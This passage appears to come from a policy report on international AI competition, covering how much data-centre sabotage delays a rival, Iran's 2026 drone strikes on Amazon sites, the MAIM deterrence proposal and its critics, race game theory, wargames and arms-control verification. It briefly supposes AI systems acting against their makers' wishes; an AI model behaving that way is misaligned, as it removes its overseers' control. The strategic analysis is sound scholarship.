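The delay an attack causes depends mostly on whether the rival can keep building. Suppose the rival's computing power doubles every year and it needs four times what it has now. If nobody interferes, it will reach its goal in two years. The table shows how long different attacks today would delay it, assuming it otherwise builds as planned.

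| What the attack does | Delay in reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Destroys half the rival's computers | 2 months |
| Destroys 90% of them | 3½ months |
| Destroys none, but stops new supply for a year | 12 months |
| Destroys 90% and stops new supply for a year | 15½ months |
| Destroys 90% and stops new supply for a year, but better algorithms are cutting the computing power needed to a third each year | 7 months |

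Destroying 90% of the computers achieves little in this example because the rival has yet to build three quarters of the computers it needs. In the last row, the goal is again two years away without an attack, and better algorithms cut the delay by more than half. That row understates the delay, since researchers also need computers to find better algorithms.

The result changes if the rival is close to its goal. If it were only a month away, destroying 90% of its computers would delay it by more than ten months, because almost everything it needs would already be built. But if training finished before the attack, the model's weights would survive.

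The rival's government could also take computers from other users. Suppose the leading AI project has a quarter of the country's computing power, and an attack destroys half of the country's computers. If the government gives the project everything that is left, the project will have twice as much computing power as before. This would badly hurt banks, shops and hospitals, so a government would hesitate to do it in peacetime, but it might not hesitate if its country had just been bombed.

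### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. It then acknowledged that drones had damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water used to put out fires had caused further damage, as Fortune (2026) reported.

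Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack seriously impaired two of them. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the others, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reported that Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Amazon said it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran hit Amazon's sites in the region several more times. During a later truce, Amazon said that restoring full service would take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

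These attacks were part of Iran's response to being bombed, and they hit sites that served ordinary customers, so they were not an attempt to stop an AI programme. But they show that a much weaker country can put a large data centre out of action for months, and that some of the work can quickly move elsewhere. Moving a bank's website is easier than moving the training of a very large model, which needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, usually in one place. A company or country with several such clusters could still move its training, and its next data centres might be better protected. Delaney mentions underground sites and training spread over many locations, but adds that both would take a lot of time and money. Forcing a rival to take these measures could slow it down even if no attack followed.

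### Attacking a nuclear-armed rival

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, considers how the American government might respond if China were about to build AGI first. Its published recommendations include an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China succeeds, and talks with China about AGI. They don't call for strikes, although some press coverage presented the report as a call to bomb Chinese data centres. According to Futurism, Stokes said that data centres can be bombed with conventional weapons but warned that this would cross a major threshold in US-China relations.

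Stokes's own analysis gives reasons for caution. AGI may not arrive at a single, visible moment, in which case the government would not know when to act. He also finds that AGI is the central goal for AI developers in Silicon Valley but not in China. A strike might therefore set back a project that China was not pursuing very hard and give it a strong reason to try harder. Stealing a model looks less dangerous than a strike, although the copy is of limited use without enough chips to run it.

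There is little precedent for bombing a nuclear-armed state's most valued technology, because governments have considered it but nearly always held back. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969. The main exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a wide margin.

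Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. They found that fear of retaliation did not generally deter attackers, who accepted high costs when they felt sufficiently threatened. However, nearly all the states attacked lacked nuclear weapons. Even against states without them, the expected cost sometimes mattered. The United States decided not to bomb North Korea's reactors in 1994 partly because it feared a large war.

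An attack on an AI programme would also be harder to keep limited. The Osirak raid hit one site and killed eleven people. To slow China or the United States for long, an attacker would probably have to hit dozens of sites, many of which also serve the economy and the armed forces. Delaney warns that the victim might see such an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended. A government that detected incoming missiles might respond before it knew they were aimed at computers.

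### The law on preventive force

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first if an attack is about to happen, but very few think it may do so because a rival could become dangerous in several years. After the Osirak raid, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel.

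Export controls involve no force, so this ban does not apply to them, although they can raise questions under trade law. Whether the ban covers sabotage is less clear. Lawyers disagree about how much damage malware must do before it counts as an armed attack, and a state that acts in secret rarely has to defend itself in public.

The rules on what an attacker may hit also protect data centres less than they protect some nuclear sites. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions specifically restricts attacks on nuclear power stations. Data centres are covered only by the general rules, which limit attacks to military targets and forbid excessive harm to civilians. A data centre used to guide missiles could qualify as a military target, but one used to train a commercial chatbot probably would not, even if the attacker feared what the model might later become.

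The law has had some effect on what governments do. In the 1980s India decided against bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because its officials feared international condemnation. In 2007 George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning. But Israel bombed it anyway, and few leaders objected. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no general sign that fear of condemnation deters attackers.

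Kreps and Fuhrmann noticed that the attacks which delayed a nuclear programme came well before the threat was imminent, when they were hardest to justify legally. This problem would be worse with AI. A government that waited until a rival was about to attack it with an AI system would have a much better legal case, but by then the rival would have trained the system and could have copies of it anywhere.

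## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for AI dominance?

An attack that delays a rival's AI programme by a few months may do the attacker more harm than good. But if a state expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them with AI, it might not make the attempt, and nobody would have to attack. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which prepares data for training AI models.

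### How MAIM would work

Delaney reduces the argument to three claims, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as its rival, though the argument also works with the roles reversed. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. It is therefore willing to sabotage American AI projects. The United States would rather slow down than risk a world war. If both governments understand this, neither has much reason to race.

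The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects. If it saw something dangerous, it could secretly damage the rival's models or equipment, then openly attack data centres with malware, then bomb them. At the top of the ladder, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone dies. Delaney's version also includes murdering leading researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, where its electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the United States.

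In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states already have the motive and means for such sabotage, so the only choice is whether to organise it. Without that organisation, governments would guess what their rivals were building and attack once they were frightened enough. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how severely, keep talking as the technology changes, and inspect one another's data centres. The original proposal would also put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

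States would have to leave their AI projects somewhat vulnerable, because a rival might see heavy fortification as a sign that the owner was preparing to race. Delaney points out that anyone who favours MAIM should therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories. If China could look inside an American project and disable it with malware, it would have less need to attack it with missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, and weak security makes theft easier. Moderate security might stop most criminals without stopping a determined state, but it would be hard to maintain that balance as AI improves criminals' hacking skills.

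At first it was unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney treats it as both and estimates how likely the prediction is to come true. He gives his first claim a 70% chance, the second 60% if the first holds, and the third 60% if both others hold. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not. In his view, whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future that the United States and China share.

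### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that AI has any of them.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
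| What triggers a response? | A nuclear attack | Gradual progress with no obvious cut-off |
| Can the other side see it coming? | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Is it clear who is responsible? | Yes | Attacks that use AI may be hard to trace |
| Could a victim still retaliate? | Very probably | Unknown |
| Would the response work? | Very probably | Uncertain, since the target may rebuild or move its computers |
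| Could the owner lose control of the technology? | Very unlikely | Plausible |
| Do both sides understand the rules? | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison was mainly a teaching aid. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but a state following MAIM would act before its rival had superintelligence, so it would not need forces that could survive a first strike. They add that the threat does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because a state that expects sabotage has reason not to race.

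They are right about retaliation, but attribution matters more than they acknowledge. They want early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, but an attack serves as a warning only if the target can tell who carried it out and why. A laboratory may mistake secret sabotage for a technical fault, and a government that can't identify its attacker doesn't know whose demands to meet. A covert attack can still cause a delay without anyone claiming it.

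Hendrycks and Khoja think the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel. They call it preemption, but "prevention" is more accurate because Iran was not about to attack. The comparison looks less encouraging now than when they made it in September 2025, because the strikes on Iran delayed the programme only briefly and a much larger war followed.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

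The first criticism came from RAND, in the same month as the proposal. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a believable threat might fail, because a state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. Like Schelling's man with the gun, the threatening state has to leave its target a way to escape the harm. If the United States would lose its programme either way, it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

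The threat is more persuasive if complying brings some benefit. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would also agree to limit its own AI. The United States would then give up a chance of dominating China but would no longer have to fear that China might dominate it. That would be much better for the United States than losing its programme and getting nothing in return, although each side would need to know that the other was keeping its promise.

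Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race despite the threat of sabotage, but they think the threat would still be useful. It could steer the state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the state kept racing through several rounds of sabotage, its rivals would at least know its intentions were hostile. The extra spending could slow a race. Proof of hostile intentions is a weaker benefit, because by then deterrence has failed and the proof mostly helps a government justify a harsher attack.

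Critics also doubt that leaders would see training a model, which is normal business today, as grounds for something as unusual as bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became accepted wisdom only after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and both superpowers had built large arsenals. If leaders need a comparable shock before they take superintelligence seriously, MAIM may come too late to stop the first attempt.

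Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one threatening everyone else. Their answer would be stronger if the attacker could be sure that its rival wanted dominance, but the same data centre might be training an AI that designs weapons or one that improves a search engine.

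Two of the RAND critics have since suggested alternatives. Mazarr favours mutual restraint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

### What would trigger the sabotage?

In MIRI's essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that MAIM's most serious flaw is its red line. Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotaging an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human involvement. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the gap between a permitted use, such as writing software, and a decisive weapon may be very short.

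A rival could also approach the line gradually. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering behind new models, and their share can grow a little with every release, so China may never be able to identify a day when the United States started a recursion. The problem resembles Schelling's example of the child who wades into the water by small steps.

Moving the line back to an earlier stage, such as the development of a model that could automate research, creates other difficulties. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended this. A model may also become more capable after its main training, when engineers give it new tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, when even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

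Inspections would make that easier, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand them. The MIRI essay points out that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to detect the violations it is threatening to punish. Otherwise, the state would have to threaten broader targets, such as ordinary data centres or other industries, and the rival would have good reason to resist what looked like blackmail.

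Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. They say governments could start with spying and introduce inspections later, as they tire of the risks of acting on poor information. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American officials have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the power grid.

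A vague line probably works better for a power grid than for AI research. Everyone notices a long blackout, and a state can stay clear of the line by leaving the grid alone. A state that wants to benefit from AI has to keep improving its models, so it will keep moving towards the line and may not know how close it is. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would be useless, and rely on constant dialogue to settle the details.

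Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can observe both. This solves much of the monitoring problem. But a country that agreed not to build large data centres would lose medical research and economic growth as well as any chance of dominance, so it would have a stronger reason to defy the threat.

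### Delay and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would buy enough time. The victim could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable. In the earlier example of a rival two years from its goal, destroying 90% of its computers delayed it by only three and a half months, so an attacker would have to strike repeatedly.

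Hendrycks and Khoja point to weaknesses that are harder to repair. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily, and the supply of advanced chips depends on so few companies that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or years. Their argument about supply is good, since in the same example, stopping new chips for a year delayed the rival far more than destroying most of the chips it had. But a state that can cut off chips through export controls may not need to threaten sabotage, and the United States is better placed to cut off China than the reverse.

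If the threat of damage to the AI project is not enough to deter a state, the attacker has to threaten something else. The MIRI essay describes this as a move from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. Punishment could deter a more determined state, but it means attacking factories, power stations or armed forces, and the victim would be more likely to retaliate.

Wildeford and Delaney think the victim might also deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear strategy, the United States warned that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney admit this would be risky, but do not think it obviously riskier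 than MAIM without agreed rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race for superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM, because frightened states would be tempted to attack. This is fair, but it doesn't show that MAIM would reduce the danger. Their example of the power grid also weakens their case. If an ambiguous American nuclear threat has kept rivals from attacking the grid, it might also keep them from attacking the country's most important data centres, which MAIM requires them to be willing to do.

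### A model of the race

Nobody can test these arguments on real superpowers, so several researchers have used game theory. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical states that each choose between developing AGI cautiously and accelerating, which means neglecting safety. One state will get AGI first, which is worth A to that state and B to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state wins with probability x, below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c, which represents accidents, misuse and the danger of war.

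A state that expects its rival to be cautious gains from accelerating if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the value of the better odds of winning. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16. The table shows what a state can expect from each combination of choices.

| | Both are cautious | It accelerates alone | It is cautious alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
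| Shared cost (c) is 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| Shared cost (c) is 20 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 |
| Shared cost is 10, but x is 0.4 | 60 | 58 | 42 | 50 |

In the top row, each state does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the shared cost rises to 20, a state that trusts its rival to be cautious will be cautious too. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it will still accelerate, because it will suffer the shared cost anyway and prefers 40 to 24.

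Abraham and colleagues do not include sabotage, but the bottom row suggests what it could do. If an accelerating state expects sabotage to remove half of its advantage, x rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and accelerating alone is no longer worthwhile even though the shared cost is only 10. Sabotage that only slows a programme could therefore deter a race, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. This holds only if the saboteur spares cautious states and the sabotage does not start a war. Even then, each state will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

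The study also models a race over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. In the top row, accelerating alone gains a state 6 more than caution does. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, caution is stable as long as it earns each state at least 0.67 more per year before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 6 per year. So restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, and it fails much sooner if neglecting safety is also more profitable in the short run.

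A state can promise to stay cautious until its rival accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. This can keep both cautious when AGI is probably far off, but only if each can tell what the other is doing. The two states may also disagree about how dangerous acceleration is, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that both know all the payoffs and weigh them identically.

### When a worse disaster does not slow the race

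In the RAND study, the fear of disaster can restrain a state that trusts its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* removes the trust by starting with a race already under way, in which one state will deploy AGI and the other will come second. The leader pays a cost I to deploy its system. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gains a prize worth V. Otherwise a disaster costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the average payoffs are

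Leading: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Following: −(1 − π) × D

The expected disaster, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state therefore prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

A nuclear first strike is different because a state that holds back avoids retaliation. In the formula given earlier, π is the chance of disarming the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation. The prize needed to justify a strike rises with D. The table compares the two cases with I at 10, π at 0.9 and a prize worth 50.

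| Damage (D) | Leading the AI race | Following in the AI race | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −65 | −100 | 122 |
| 10,000 | −965 | −1,000 | 1,122 |

The prize of 50 is too small to justify a nuclear strike in either row. In the AI race, leading is 35 better than following in both rows, although the leader expects to be much worse off than if nobody had built AGI. The paper calls the range of prizes that produce this result the "suicide region". In the top row it runs from about 11 to 122, and a larger disaster widens it.

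A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to race. Suppose it gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 89%. With D at 1,000, that one-point difference is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deploying, so the state would race even if there were no prize for winning. If both states think this way, fear of disaster makes them race faster.

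These results depend on the assumption that the rival will deploy AGI if the state does not. If neither deployed it, both would get zero, which is far better than −65. The results also depend on the assumption, questioned earlier, that the loser cannot retaliate. If it could, the costs would no longer cancel.

Sabotage is also missing from the model, although it would take place before anyone had won. Suppose that each state tries to sabotage the other just before it deploys, and succeeds with probability m, in which case neither gets AGI. The advantage of leading then falls from 35 to

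(1 − m) × π × V − I

If sabotage has an even chance of success, this is still 12.5, so the state races. The threat deters it only if m is above about 78%. But if trying to lead also brought penalties worth 20 on average, such as damage to other industries, an m of just over one third would be enough. This supports the MIRI essay's view that sabotage needs to be either very reliable or accompanied by punishment, which brings its own dangers.

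The paper's own remedies have a similar effect because they treat the leader and the follower differently. A fine that only the leader pays, or a promise to share the winnings, raises the prize needed to justify deploying. In the example, the follower's share would have to be about 48% for the leader to hold back for as long as the two states' joint interest required. The paper also finds that inspections could calm the early stages of a race but cause a sprint at the end, when the trailing state sees it is about to lose and rushes out an unsafe system. Under MAIM, that state could use sabotage instead.

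### When states can sabotage or pause

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage among the players' choices. In its simplest model, the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once. Their economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage.

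MAIM's supporters want the threat of sabotage to prevent a race without anyone having to carry it out, but in Root's model both states carry it out and both end up worse off. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, and each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition can help states cooperate in Abraham and colleagues' model. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's models when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, systems that act against their makers' wishes, and the spread of AGI to other countries.

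*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, each of two states either races to superintelligence, with a 15% risk that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, or pauses to make it safe. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds of winning. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1, and C is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale.

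The table applies their formulas to two equally advanced states. Uncertainty here means doubt about whether being ahead will lead to victory.

| | A mutual pause can last if C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

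In the top row, a state will race if it considers a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it will pause if it trusts its rival to pause too. Above 8.9, it will pause whether or not it trusts its rival. Many people would put human extinction far above 8.9, so in the model, self-interested states have a strong reason to pause, provided their leaders believe the 15% figure.

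The two states may not reach that point together. Suppose one has a lead that gives it an 88% chance of winning when both choose the same pace. If uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, the leader would pause once C exceeded about 1.4, even if its rival kept racing. The rival would race until C exceeded about 3.6, even if the leader had paused, because cutting corners would be its best chance of catching up. A leader in this position might be the one threatening sabotage, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to protect a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

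The case for a pause depends heavily on the model's assumption that one state still eventually builds superintelligence and that its system is perfectly safe. A pause would be much less attractive if it only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

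They also argue that governments are becoming more worried, which would raise C. Their evidence includes polls of Americans and, from 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. None of this shows how much risk Chinese leaders see or what either government would give up to reduce it.

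### What players do in wargames

Wargames show what people do under pressure, when they may not calculate as carefully as game theory assumes. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and other actors in an AI race. According to the game's developers, a race usually breaks out, and governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The threat of attack is therefore plausible, but in the games where governments attacked, it had not persuaded the leader to stop.

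Abecassis reports in the MIRI essay that in the exercises of this kind he has joined, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret. Both programmes slowed, but he had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes halt AI development in any game. He acknowledges that his sample is small. These games look more like Root's model, in which both sides carry out sabotage, than the stable standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues want. But players may attack more readily than real leaders would, because nobody dies if they make a mistake.

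## Can limits on AI be verified when the capability is software?

States consider sabotage because they do not trust a rival's promise to hold back. Verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, might remove the need to attack. The rival may still be tempted to cheat, but other states would find out while they had time to respond, so they would have less reason to attack as a precaution.

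### How much warning is enough?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models an agreement between a state that could arm in secret and a rival that watches it. The agreement can hold if the state expects cheating to leave it worse off on average than keeping its promise.

In the earlier model of decline, for example, the whole prize was worth 10, and a war today was worth 5.5 to the declining state and 3.5 to the rising one. If the rising state promised not to grow stronger, the declining state could let it have as much as 4.5 and be no worse off than in a war. But if the rising state succeeded in secretly building up its power, it could secure 6.5, which is 2 more than the agreement gives it. If its rival caught it first and attacked, it would get only 3.5, which is 1 less than the agreement gives it.

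Let s be the chance that a secret programme succeeds before the rival can react, and t the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. If the programme costs 0.1, the rising state keeps its promise when

2 × s ≤ 0.1 + (1 − s) × t × 1

The left side is the average gain from success. The right side is the cost of the programme plus the average loss from being caught.

| Chance that a secret programme succeeds before the rival reacts (s) | Chance of detection needed to deter it (t) |
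|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 35% | 92% |
| 40% | No level is enough |

If cheating is slow, detection can be far from perfect and still be enough. In the last row, even certain detection fails because the programme is too likely to finish before the rival can act. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that a state can do little arming before its rival reacts. That assumption was reasonable for battleships, which took years to build. If an AI project could go from a breakthrough to superintelligence within weeks, inspectors might accurately report the violation too late for the rival to stop it.

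How much monitoring a limit needs also depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons change little when both sides already have many. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence would need closer monitoring than a limit on some form of AI that both sides already had.

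### Why states refuse inspectors

A state could make cheating easy to detect by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Few states have done so, because inspectors may also learn where the state is weak.

In the example, suppose a secret programme has a 20% chance of success. The rising state could always expel the inspectors and start building openly, for an expected payoff of 0.2 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.1 = 4. It won't accept less from an agreement, so its rival can get at most 6. A war was worth 5.5 to the rival before the inspections. If the inspectors learned enough to raise that above 6, the rival would do better to attack, and no division of the prize would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. It creates a new commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot promise to ignore what it has learned.

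Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq in the 1990s. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors investigating the weapons would also learn how he was protected. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials worry that accepting inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman therefore reject the common view that he was bluffing to deter Iran. They think the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off, but that probably goes too far, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

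The trade-off also helps explain why the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships but no treaty limited armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so nobody had to admit inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its military supplies had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

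Careful design can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The treaty signed in 1987 gave inspectors much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, American inspectors used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar device that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell apart the SS-20 and the SS-25, two missiles that looked identical from outside.

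Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. After the CIA used the inspection teams in Iraq, a government would have good reason to doubt that an inspector would keep its secrets.

### Nuclear technology, satellites and AI

Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute the differences to two properties. One is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might discover.

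| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships: states rely on spies or limited inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states can accept close inspection | Satellites since the 1970s, and AI: a "dead zone" for arms control |

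A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to look closely. But inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They accepted inspections anyway, which also let West Germany show Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

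Satellites are a more discouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on banning anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989, without success. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections could have settled some doubts about what a spacecraft was for, but American officials feared that they would expose other military and commercial satellites.

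Vaynman and Volpe think the same two problems are worse for AI. A program that guides drones over farmland can also look for targets, and one company's models may serve banks, hospitals and armies. To check how a state uses its models, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and military plans. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

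### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe would make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. They propose a cartel in which the leading states and companies agree on standards and impose stricter terms on outsiders. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware and keep records that explain their decisions. Members would audit each other, and allies that wanted advanced military AI would have to follow the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, works in a similar way.

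Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons, because governments buy a great deal of AI and could refuse to buy from companies outside it. The American chemical industry accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

A watermark helps only if a state attaches it. A government that wanted to hide a weapon could run it on an unmarked civilian model, so inspectors would still have to search civilian systems. Vaynman and Volpe reply that cheating becomes harder once states build their military systems around the rules. They compare this to Iran's case, in which earlier promises of openness made nuclear work harder to hide.

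The cartel also depends on conditions that may not hold. Vaynman and Volpe say being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its adversaries, any advantage from cheating must be limited and short-lived, and inspections must not expose sensitive company information. The first condition excludes cases where one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is where the commitment problem is most dangerous. A cartel might therefore calm ordinary military competition without reassuring a state that feared permanent defeat.

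### Is a superintelligence project different?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that states probably cannot verify limits on AI in general, but think states could verify a ban on building superintelligence. Such a project would currently need recognisable AI chips and the largest data centres, which satellites can find without anyone's consent. The economy would not yet depend on superintelligence, because nobody would have built it. A state could also protect its military secrets by keeping the largest training sites separate from the computers its armed forces use.

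They add that verification can be imperfect because neither state wants to race. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%.

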